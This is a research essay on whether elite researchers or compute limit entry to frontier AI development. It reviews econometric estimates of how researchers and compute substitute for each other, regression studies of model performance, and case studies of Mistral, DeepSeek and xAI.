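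Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced K in the production function with the number of near-frontier experiments, E = xK/T. T is the training compute of the lab's own models, so K/T is the number of full-size training runs that its experiment compute could cover. The factor x allows for learning from smaller runs. If results carry over reliably from experiments a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. The equation becomes:

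ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T + constant

This time the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and experiments cannot replace each other at all.

### Why the estimates disagree

The two estimates are based on the same purchases but measure the price of compute differently. Over the period, compute became much cheaper relative to pay, and labs spent a growing share of their money on it. A buyer who needs two things in fixed proportions spends a smaller share on whichever gets cheaper. The labs did the opposite, which suggests that they were using compute in place of people.

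But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. If computation falls to a tenth of its earlier price while a frontier model needs 1,000 times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs 100 times as much as before. A lab that spends a growing share of its budget on these experiments as their price rises probably can't do without them.

Whitfill and Wu saw arguments for both versions. The first uses better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate of σ, and the estimate changed enormously. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings "inconclusive".

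Davidson gives a reason to doubt that near-frontier experiments are as essential as the second estimate implies. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did. Extra researchers could have made up for some of the missing experiments, but only if the elasticity were above zero. Davidson's guess, made before Whitfill and Wu published their estimates, corresponds to an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. In the example with equal weights, the lab with a tenth of its rival's compute would then have 28% to 32% of its rival's effort.

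AI researchers whom Forethought interviewed expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck, but thought that a great deal more thinking could get significantly more out of the same chips, through better experimental design, better choice of projects and smaller tests (Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*).

### What each estimate would mean for a new lab

If the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, the argument that a shortage of researchers limits the number of labs fails, because it depends on compute being unable to replace missing researchers. A company with a tenth of its rival's researchers could match the rival's research output with two and a half times the compute, at least if researchers and compute are weighted equally. That would be expensive, but possible for the richest companies.

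But an elasticity that high can't hold at the extremes. Under the formula, a lab with no compute would still produce 32% of its rival's research effort, which is absurd in a field that depends on running experiments. An estimate based on labs that all had plenty of both researchers and compute may be a poor guide to a newcomer with almost none of one.

An elasticity near zero would support the claim that money and chips cannot replace researchers, but it would also mean that a brilliant team cannot overcome a shortage of chips. How much the shortage hurts the team depends on the size of the models it builds. T is the training compute of the lab's own models, so a lab with a tenth of its rival's experiment compute can run as many full-size experiments if it also trains its models with a tenth of the compute. Its research would not suffer, but with smaller models it might get near the frontier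 but not reach it.

Good researchers might also raise x, the factor for learning from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, so it does not affect their estimate of σ. But if one team can learn from experiments a tenth of the size another team needs, it can make the same progress with a tenth of the compute. Elite researchers could then save a lab much compute even if hiring more ordinary researchers saved none.

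### Weak points in the data

Whitfill and Wu's headcounts come from PitchBook, a company database, and include sales and operations staff as well as researchers. This isn't a problem if the share of researchers stayed constant, but a lab that launches a popular product may hire many people who do no research.

The figures for experiment compute are even less reliable. Whitfill and Wu took one reported ratio, OpenAI's 2024 spending of one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute, and applied it to every lab in every year. Epoch AI notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separated the two categories, and estimates that about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on both went on the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs' share at 9.6%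 for OpenAI, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. OpenAI therefore spent about nine dollars on experiments and other development work for every dollar on final runs, compared with the 33 cents implied by the ratio Whitfill and Wu used.

A constant error of that kind would not bias the elasticity, because each lab's constant would absorb it, but a change over the decade in the ratio of experiment compute to training compute would. Nobody has published figures that could show whether the ratio changed. The second estimate is especially vulnerable to such a change, because if experiment compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, leaving only headcount for the regression to explain. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

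The pay figures are partly guesswork too. Company accounts cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu used job advertisements, salary websites and news reports to estimate what a mid-level research scientist earned, and assumed that salary made up 40% of total pay. An estimate for mid-level scientists is a poor guide to what labs pay the top researchers they compete for.

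The results also change when Whitfill and Wu vary the method. Using only DeepMind, which has the best pay data, they get 2.30 and −0.01. Using local wages to correct for other influences on pay and compute, they get 2.77 and 0.13. But the first estimate falls to 1.49 if they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 if they calculate compute prices differently. An estimate of 0.89 would make researchers and compute complements rather than substitutes, although they describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. Neither 0.89 nor 1.49 is statistically distinguishable from 1. In the equal-weights example, matching a rival with a tenth of its compute would take about 4 times as many researchers at 1.49, and about 24 times as many at 0.89.

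More fundamentally, the method assumes labs could hire as many researchers as they wanted at the going rate. If researchers are in short supply, they could not. When a lab buys more chips because it can't find people, its compute per employee rises, and in the regression this looks like evidence that chips replace people well. The first estimate could therefore be too high because researchers were scarce.

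### Quantity and quality

Whitfill and Wu treat all staff as identical, which is the most serious gap for the question of who can reach the frontier. Their data don't distinguish a lab of 500 with twenty elite researchers from a lab of 500 with none. They estimate how well compute replaces an average employee, but the claim about researchers concerns a few unusual ones.

Compute could be a better or worse substitute for top researchers than for ordinary engineers. A lab with spare chips can try hundreds of settings automatically and save an ordinary engineer weeks of tuning, but the chips won't help it decide which line of research to abandon. However, if a top researcher's main skill is choosing experiments that work, as in Epoch AI's superstar example, compute may be a rather good substitute, because a less gifted researcher could make up the difference by running more experiments.

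*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. There is little evidence to test this. Davidson reports a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times faster. The sample is small, and the question was about replacing everyone, so the answers don't show how much of the gain would come from the first ten or twenty people.

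*TasteVal* (2026) gives a more direct way to measure quality. It compares AI systems with human experts on experimental taste, the ability to choose informative experiments, and expresses better taste as a multiple of compute. Someone with a multiplier of two gets as much from one chip as another person gets from two. Similar measurements of many human researchers could show how far ahead the best are and how much compute would make up the difference. But the tasks run on a single H100 chip and give quick, clear scores, while frontier experiments need far more chips and take much longer, and their results may still be ambiguous.

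### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill propose giving randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and measuring how much each discovers. Random assignment would remove the tendency for the best researchers to have the most compute. They also want tests of how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones, which would show how much researchers can learn from experiments on few chips. They acknowledge that testing this at frontier scale requires a frontier training run, so only a few organisations could do it.

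Cunningham and colleagues propose randomly varying how much research labour and experiment compute teams inside a lab receive. Because this is expensive, they also suggest a cheaper version that uses AI systems as the labour. Cheaper still would be to ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers and the same compute, twice the compute and the same researchers, or twice both.

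Together, the first two answers would show which input is in short supply, which the elasticity alone can't do. A manager who expected 10% more progress from doubling the researchers and 60% more from doubling the compute would be describing a lab limited by compute. Such answers would be much less useful for estimating the elasticity. With equal weights on researchers and compute, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 47% if the elasticity is 2.58, by 41% if it is 1, and by 38% if it is 0.7, and no manager can guess that precisely. An elasticity near zero would stand out, because doubling the researchers would then achieve almost nothing. Questions about tenfold changes would separate the other three cases better, since effort would rise 4.6-fold, 3.2-fold and 2.4-fold, in the same order, but managers have less experience of such changes.

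Randomising teams inside one lab would also miss some of what elite researchers contribute. A team without one could still use the lab's code, ask elite researchers on other teams for advice, and follow a research plan they had drawn up, whereas a new lab would have none of that help.

Cunningham and colleagues also ask labs to publish staff numbers by seniority, counting researchers and engineers separately. That would let economists estimate a separate elasticity for senior researchers, although seniority is only a rough guide to ability. The managers' survey could also include a question about how much ten of the field's best researchers would add, compared with spending the same money on chips. It would need to cover labs some months behind the frontier as well as the leaders, because a lab that already employs hundreds of excellent researchers may have little use for ten more.

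## What statistical comparisons of models attribute to compute and to the developer

No lab has assigned researchers and chips at random, so economists have to rely on comparisons of existing models. If two developers use the same amount of training compute in the same year and one produces a much better model, something about that developer explains the difference, and its researchers are an obvious candidate.

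Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, made this comparison for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured capability by score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, adjusted for lucky guesses. Most of the models came from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models whose weights anyone can download, and they added proprietary models from other sources. They calculated training compute as six times the number of parameters (weights) times the number of tokens (text fragments) in the training data.

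### The regression

Their equation, with the estimated coefficient on compute filled in, is:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The score is y, and the left-hand side is its log-odds, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 40% to about 59%. The period effect is the gain all developers made as methods improved. Ten major companies each have their own developer effect, and the remaining developers share three effects, according to size. The model effect is the part of the log-odds that the other terms don't explain.

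Dividing any of these effects by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it to a multiple of compute. The effect for the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, is 0.69, so matching that period's models with the methods of early 2023 would have taken 7.5 times as much compute.

The period effects, however, probably reflect changes in which models people uploaded as well as better methods. If they reflected only better methods, the effect of 0.70 for the middle period would mean that shared progress stopped after the first half of 2024, which is hard to believe.

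### How the decomposition divides the credit

Compute, period and developer together explain 53% of the variation in scores. That 53% is hard to divide among them because they overlap. For example, a high score for an OpenAI model could reflect its high compute, its developer, or both. Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit.

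Suppose compute alone explained 40% of the variation, the developer alone 30%, and both together 50%. Compute would add 40 percentage points if counted first and 20 if counted second, an average of 30. The developer would add 30 if counted first and 10 if counted second, an average of 20. Either factor could explain 20 of the points, and the method splits these equally between the two, whatever the true cause.

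By this method, compute explains 32% of the variation across all 809 models and 45% among the 122 models from major developers. The developer explains about 18% in the full sample and 14% among the major developers' models. When Mertens and colleagues split those 122 models by size, the developer explains as much as 34%. Shared progress explains 3% to 10%.

The remaining 32% to 47% is specific to individual models. Among the major developers, models at the 90th percentile turn compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, after allowing for developer and period. That 41-fold gap is equivalent to the difference between scoring 40% and scoring 70%. Because the gap is between models from the same companies, a company's general level of talent can't explain it. Mertens and colleagues suggest experimentation, specialisation and differences in fine-tuning as explanations.

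How much of the variation in scores a factor explains is little guide to whether that factor is necessary. Models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th, so differences in compute can explain much of the variation. If every developer had equally good researchers, researchers would explain none of it, even if they were essential. The data also include no company that bought the chips and never produced a model worth releasing, which is the most important case for judging whether a shortage of researchers limits who can reach the frontier.

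### The frontier and the 5,000-fold increase

The study's best-known result, that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, comes from a separate calculation. Mertens and colleagues took the highest-scoring models from the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and divided each model's score among the parts of the equation. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's.

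The change between the two models, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds, is easier to interpret. Compute contributed 2.9, so more compute could explain the whole improvement. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between developers added 0.3, while the model effect subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 scored worse than expected from its compute.

But this assumes that frontier compute grew about 5,000-fold, which is doubtful. GPT-4.5's compute is an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and Llama 2 70B was not the best model of its time, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites 4.1-fold annual growth in the compute budgets of notable models, or about ninefold over the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5.

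When Mertens and colleagues left out the 16 estimates, the best model in the last period was DeepSeek-V3, and the growth in compute fell to about 80-fold. The score rose by 1.8 between the two models, and compute still contributed 1.5 of that.

Even 80-fold looks too high. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token. The study's figure for its compute, 10^25.8 FLOP, is what the formula gives for all 671 billion. Counting only the active parameters, as Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) does for newer models, gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 18 times less and only about four times what Llama 2 70B used. At 0.79 per tenfold increase, compute would then explain roughly a quarter of the improvement, although correcting every model of this type would also change the 0.79. The finding that scale dominates the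 frontier therefore depends heavily on one website's estimate for GPT-4.5.

### Why the developer matters more for smaller models

Mertens and colleagues also looked at how little compute developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score of 15%. Among major developers, the compute required fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. When small developers are included, it fell about 8,000-fold. Developer effects and shared progress contributed about equally to the 50-fold drop.

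This is partly because a developer that is ten times as efficient as its rivals gains little against one with a thousand times the compute, but among models of similar size its efficiency can decide the ranking. Small training runs also need so little compute that developers can repeat them with many variations. And developers can distil small models from large ones, in which case the compute formula leaves out the compute used to train the large model. Nvidia made Minitron 4B this way, by cutting down a bigger model and retraining what remained.

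Better data seems to help small models especially. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) took one published model recipe and one public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data had the same effect as using 12 times the compute, and the newest recipe had the same effect as using 3.7 times the compute. Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less for large models, which have spare capacity for mediocre text.

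An entrant willing to trail the leaders needs less compute than they did. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match a level somebody has already reached falls between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the data. At the 16-fold rate, a company that arrives a year late needs about 6% of the leader's compute. The paper forecasts a 20-fold fall for the following year, with a range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

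### What a developer effect measures

The table gives the developer effects for seven of the ten companies as multiples of compute. The second column of figures compares each company with DeepSeek across all models, and the third makes the same comparison among the 61 larger models from major developers. Both columns were calculated from the study's coefficients.

| Developer | Compared with small developers, all models | Compared with DeepSeek, all models | Compared with DeepSeek, larger models |
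|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 60.5 | 27 | 1.3 |
| xAI | 13 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Anthropic | 8.7 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Google | 6.2 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Meta | 4.8 | 2.1 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 1 | 1 |

The first column of figures probably doesn't measure the quality of a company's researchers, because it puts Microsoft far ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic, and DeepSeek last of the seven, which doesn't match what these companies achieved at the frontier. Among larger models, Microsoft's advantage over DeepSeek almost disappears, and xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic lead. Nvidia narrowly beats Microsoft in the full sample but comes last among larger models by a margin too wide to be real, so 61 models are probably too few to support a ranking. DeepSeek's low figure may be due in large part to how the study counts parameters.

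The estimated effects for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek are also too imprecise to distinguish statistically from zero. OpenAI's standard error implies a 95% range from about 0.2 to more than 500 times a small developer's efficiency.

Mertens and colleagues say that a developer effect can include fine-tuning methods, good data, teacher models and engineering skill. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions Microsoft's Phi models as an example of what synthetic data, meaning text written by other models, can achieve. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues from experience that data accounts for much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. Good researchers choose good data, but a company can also buy it. Epoch AI notes that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. To the extent that money buys better data, a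 high developer effect may reflect a company's budget as much as its staff.

A developer can also aim its training at a particular test. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on a set of hard mathematics problems, the gap in efficiency between individual models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suspect that some developers had concentrated on mathematics. A company that trained on material resembling MMLU-Pro questions would also look efficient without being better at much else.

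Some developer advantages are surely real. DeepMind's Gopher model from 2021 beat the open models Pythia and Cerebras-GPT from 2023. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a LessWrong post, attributes this to the open models' developers being behind where DeepMind had been two years earlier, rather than to a simple mistake. DeepMind's lead could reflect better researchers or unpublished know-how, and the comparison can't separate the two.

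### Talented teams get more compute

The regression can't fully separate the effects of compute and talent, because strong teams can raise more money for compute and labs with more compute attract strong researchers. Suppose an admired team raises enough money for ten times a rival's compute and also gets three times as much out of each chip. Its effective compute is 30 times the rival's. On a logarithmic scale, the regression would attribute about two-thirds of that advantage to compute and a third to the developer, although all of it came from the team. When good researchers join a lab because it has chips, the regression instead gives the developer too much credit, since part of the developer effect exists only because of the compute.

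Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, describes a related problem. He was criticising Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who had used a similar regression without developer effects. Labs decide how large a model to train after small experiments have told them how good their methods are. In Whitfill's simplified version, a model's error L depends on the amount of training data D, the date t and the quality of the lab's methods relative to others at that date, ε:

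ln L = constant − β ln D − γt − βε

Nobody outside a lab observes ε, the quality of its methods. If labs with better methods also use more data, a regression that omits ε overstates β, the effect of data. If they use less data because they are already ahead, it understates β. Whitfill thinks either is possible. He simulated methods improving by 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between good methods and large datasets was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Anson Ho accepted in Epoch AI's review that the objection could be "devastating" for his own estimates.

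The developer effects in Mertens and colleagues' regression remove part of this bias by accounting for each company's lasting advantages. They don't account for choices within a company, so if a lab saves its largest training run for its best methods, the regression will still overstate the effect of compute.

Compute figures can also reflect skill. Patel and Han think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made enormous runs possible, since training at scale tends to become unstable or run out of memory. A company whose large runs keep failing has no large model to include in the data, so the ability to complete such a run is included in the regression's estimate of the effect of compute.

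OpenAI may have had this problem. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Pachocki, published figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on how well its successive base models predict unseen code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the models' prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. A pseudonymous LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and increased compute in quick steps. The user treats this mundane account as the default explanation, without claiming to know it is true. If it is right, a leading lab with plenty of chips and elite researchers failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and a regression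 on its finished models would attribute much of the later jump to compute.

### Methods that work better at larger scale

Mertens and colleagues assume that a better method has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor, whether the model is small or large. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training models of up to 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Most refinements to the transformer after 2017 each had less effect than doubling compute, and the effect was about the same at every size they tried. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one.

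Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers gives a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for balancing model size against data, gives a further 3.7-fold gain, and everything else considered adds 2.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the first two make up 88% of the total gain of about 3,360-fold. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

Google's researchers published both ideas, so every developer could use them, but those with the most chips gained the most. This favours compute over researchers as an explanation of who leads. But when a good idea looks unimpressive in a small test, a lab needs either someone with the judgement to back it anyway or enough compute to try it at scale.

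If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of the effect that Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute comes from methods that help more as compute grows, and no regression can cleanly separate the two. Mertens and colleagues checked whether the coefficient on compute rose over time, and it went from 0.64 to 0.80. The difference was not statistically significant, but it could still matter, because between two models 10,000-fold apart in compute, an extra 0.16 per tenfold increase adds 0.64 to the log-odds, almost as much as all the shared progress in the study.

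Epoch AI's review finds scale dependence plausible but notes that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. It adds that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale dependence does.

### Reinforcement learning and newer models

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no figures for the compute those models used while reasoning. Including them made progress at the frontier appear less dependent on scale, though compute remained the largest factor.

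Developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning since the period these data cover. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures and that reasoning models were driving the increase. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed quality of pretraining rises about half as fast as the capability of the best models.

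A regression on pretraining compute would attribute gains from reinforcement learning to the developer or to the individual model. Reinforcement learning also takes a great deal of compute, so some of what might look like the effect of talent could be the effect of compute. Nobody has published enough figures to separate the two.

Magic's results from September 2026 show how far a small team can make up for a shortage of chips in pretraining. Over nearly two years, Magic combined dozens of changes to the model, the training method and the data. It then matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the compute, at a cost of around $0.5 million. A run ten times larger beat every base model whose weights are public. Magic could not compare its pretraining with that of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which keep their base models private. After a short course of reinforcement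 learning, its larger model solved 72% of a private set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 65% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which presumably had far more reinforcement learning.

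## Three fast entrants: Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI

Statistical comparisons cover finished models, so they show little about how a new company builds one. Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI all started in 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best model, and all three closed much of the gap within two years. xAI led one ranking for a few weeks in 2025, but by late 2026 all three were behind again.

In the table, months run from April 2023 for Mistral and from July 2023 for DeepSeek and xAI. The scores in the last row come from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026), whose Intelligence Index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The best model in late October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58.

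| | Mistral | DeepSeek | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Three researchers from DeepMind and Meta | Liang Wenfeng, who ran a hedge fund | Elon Musk and 11 others, many from leading labs |
| Size of team | 18 authors on its first model | 197 authors on V3 | 11 co-founders besides Musk at the start |
| Chips | About 4,000 for Large 4 in 2026 | 2,048 for V3's final run | More than 200,000 by early 2026 |
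| First language model | 5 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| First model close to the best | 10 months (Mistral Large) | 18 months (R1) | 19 months (Grok 3) |
| Distance from the best at that point | Below GPT-4, then 11 months old | About 4 months | Roughly level |
| Late 2026 | 26 points | 32 points | Behind Anthropic, according to its own managers |

### Mistral

Mistral's founders had very recent experience building large models. Arthur Mensch came from Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Mensch co-wrote the DeepMind paper that introduced Chinchilla scaling. Lample and Lacroix had worked on LLaMA, the language model Meta released two months before the three founded Mistral in Paris. Investors gave the company €105 million before it had a product.

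Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023. Its paper lists 18 authors, four of whom were also among the 14 on the LLaMA paper, so part of the team had just done similar work at Meta. The model was good for its size but far from the frontier. It scored 60% on MMLU, the easier predecessor of the MMLU-Pro test, compared with 86% for GPT-4. Mistral Large reached 81% in February 2024. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so even then Mistral was well over a year behind OpenAI's internal work.

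Mistral has never closed that gap. It trained its latest flagship, the roughly trillion-parameter Large 4, from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that the cluster draws 10 megawatts, "a fraction of what all the competitors use".

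In independent tests, the October 2026 preview of Mistral's Large 4 scored higher than any other model from outside the United States and China, but lower than open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek (Downing, 2026, *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). The released version scored 26 on the current Intelligence Index (Maier, 2026, *Le Chonk on the Scales*). Mistral describes it as the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) for coding, and reports a score of 19.7% on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, just above 19.3% for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. But Artificial Analysis measured 28% on that test for the October version of the DeepSeek model.

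If compute is the binding constraint, a capable team with few chips should get fairly close to the frontier and then stay behind. The same should happen if know-how is the constraint, because what Mistral's founders had learned at DeepMind and Meta by early 2023 has become dated. Mistral's own figures slightly favour the compute explanation. Three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28% to 41%, so the team could still make good use of more compute with its existing methods.

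Compute may not be the whole explanation. Chinese developers have faced American restrictions on chips for years, and four of them had better open models than Mistral in October. Nobody has published enough about the four developers' clusters to show whether they had more chips than Mistral or used them better.

### DeepSeek's chips and the cost of V3

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had earlier co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used machine learning to trade shares. In 2021 High-Flyer built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The United States restricted sales of those chips to China in October 2022. When High-Flyer set up DeepSeek the following year, the new lab had a cluster that most start-ups could not have afforded and that a Chinese rival could no longer legally buy.

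DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and reported a training cost of $5.6 million. It calculated this figure by multiplying the 2.788 million chip-hours used in the final run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The run used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the first American export rules. Almost all of the hours went to pretraining, and the rest went to extending the amount of text the model could handle at once and to a short period of fine-tuning.

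The figure leaves out earlier research, trial runs, salaries and the purchase of chips. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs accounted for between 9.6% and 22.6% of development compute at the three companies they examined. If V3's final run had a similar share, all the compute for developing it would have cost about $25 million to $58 million at the same rental price. If each of the 148 people credited with research and engineering on V3 cost $200,000 a year (an invented figure), a year of their work would add about $30 million, more than five times the cost of the final run.

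Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, mention experts who put the true compute costs much higher, closer to half a billion dollars. That figure is more plausible as the cost of DeepSeek's whole stock of chips than as the cost of one model, but an entrant would have to buy or rent that stock before it could train anything. Taking $5.6 million as the cost of entry therefore understates how much money and chips matter.

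DeepSeek used V3 as the base for R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. By its own tests, R1 was about as good at mathematics and programming as OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had first released as a preview four months earlier. DeepSeek later said the extra training cost $294,000. OpenAI had published little about how it trained o1. Although OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, DeepSeek's speed still suggests that it had people who could work out a new method without having worked on it at OpenAI.

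### Where DeepSeek's researchers came from

Vipra and Korinek argued that new entrants must hire from the market leaders for at least some roles. DeepSeek is the best test of that argument, and Zegart and Johnston, at Stanford's Hoover Institution, collected the most detailed evidence on it. They used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research publications, to look up the careers of the 223 people listed as contributors to DeepSeek's first five papers, from January 2024 to February 2025. They found records for 211 of them and affiliations for 201.

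Of those 201 researchers, 111 (55%) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Only 49 had ever been affiliated with an institution in the United States, 31 of them for just one year. In these data, the 49 had links to 65 American institutions, and no single institution, AI labs included, was linked to more than three of them.

The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update covers seven papers and 356 authors. The result barely changed. Of the 271 authors whose affiliations were known, 145 (53.5%) had worked or studied only in China. The number with American ties rose to 80. These 80 were the most cited group, and most are now in China.

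The share is lower among the people who mattered most. Zegart and Johnston identified a "Key Team" of 31 researchers who had contributed to every paper, and in the update only ten of them had wholly Chinese careers. The other 21 had worked or studied abroad or had no recorded affiliation. The full sample also includes people who did no research and had less reason to study abroad. V3's 197 authors, for example, include 30 who labelled data and 17 in business and compliance. So "over half never left China" describes the company as a whole better than it describes the people who made its main technical decisions.

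The career data are also rough. Zegart and Johnston found current American affiliations that include Boston Children's Hospital, the drug company Otsuka and a firm called Health First. These are unlikely employers for DeepSeek staff, and the catalogue has probably merged some of them with other researchers of the same name. Such errors give people foreign careers they never had, which would make the Chinese share look too small. But a catalogue of publications also misses study or work abroad that produced no publications, which would make the share look too large. It may also count Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, which has trained many Chinese AI researchers, as a Chinese institution.

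These problems are too small to change the conclusion that a lab near the frontier doesn't need a supply of people from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Three-quarters of the authors with known affiliations had no recorded American affiliation, and most of the rest had spent a year or less in the United States. DeepSeek's staff could still be exceptional. China trains many engineers, and Liang may have found some of the best before anyone else was looking.

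Zegart and Johnston used citation counts to compare the researchers' experience. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations and the median member of the Key Team had 501, compared with 338 for the 265 people credited on a safety report on OpenAI's o1. The average was far higher at OpenAI, at 4,403 compared with just over 1,000 at DeepSeek, because a few OpenAI researchers are very well known. This fits the view that a lab can get close to the frontier with a consistently good team and few stars. But citations are a crude measure of the ability to run a large project, and they rise after a success. By June 2026 the median for all DeepSeek authors had reached 681, partly because so many people had cited DeepSeek's own papers.

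The papers also contain rare evidence on how many people a lab needs. DeepSeek marked 18 of R1's 194 contributors as core. If those 18 were elite researchers, the minimum team is much closer to Luan's preferred ten than to 50, and Rao's pool of 1,000 could staff about 55 labs. That estimate is probably too high, because the 18 built on a base model that a larger group had already trained. If the minimum is the whole Key Team of 31, the pool could staff 32 labs.

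DeepSeek seems to have kept that group together. The update again found 31 people who appeared on every paper. Anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five, so these are the same 31 people unless the matching of names changed. Some may have left and still been credited for earlier work. xAI, by contrast, had lost all its co-founders by March 2026.

### DeepSeek in 2026

DeepSeek kept its team but still fell behind the leaders. It updated V3 several times and released a preview of its successor, V4, in April 2026, 16 months after V3 (release list, DeepSeek 2026). In September it introduced V4.1-Flash, a smaller model with a new design that uses 16 billion of its 552 billion parameters to produce each token. DeepSeek (2026) reported that this model beat the larger V4-Pro, and the company began phasing out V4-Pro a month after its full release.

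The October version of V4.1-Flash scored 32 on the Intelligence Index, tying for first among models whose weights were already available. It was 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and four behind Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. A larger V4.1 Pro appeared to be in limited testing in November. *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), a Chinese news item from 快科技, cites one developer's report that DeepSeek's service now passed 32 of his 50 private test tasks, up from 24 for the August version of V4 Pro.

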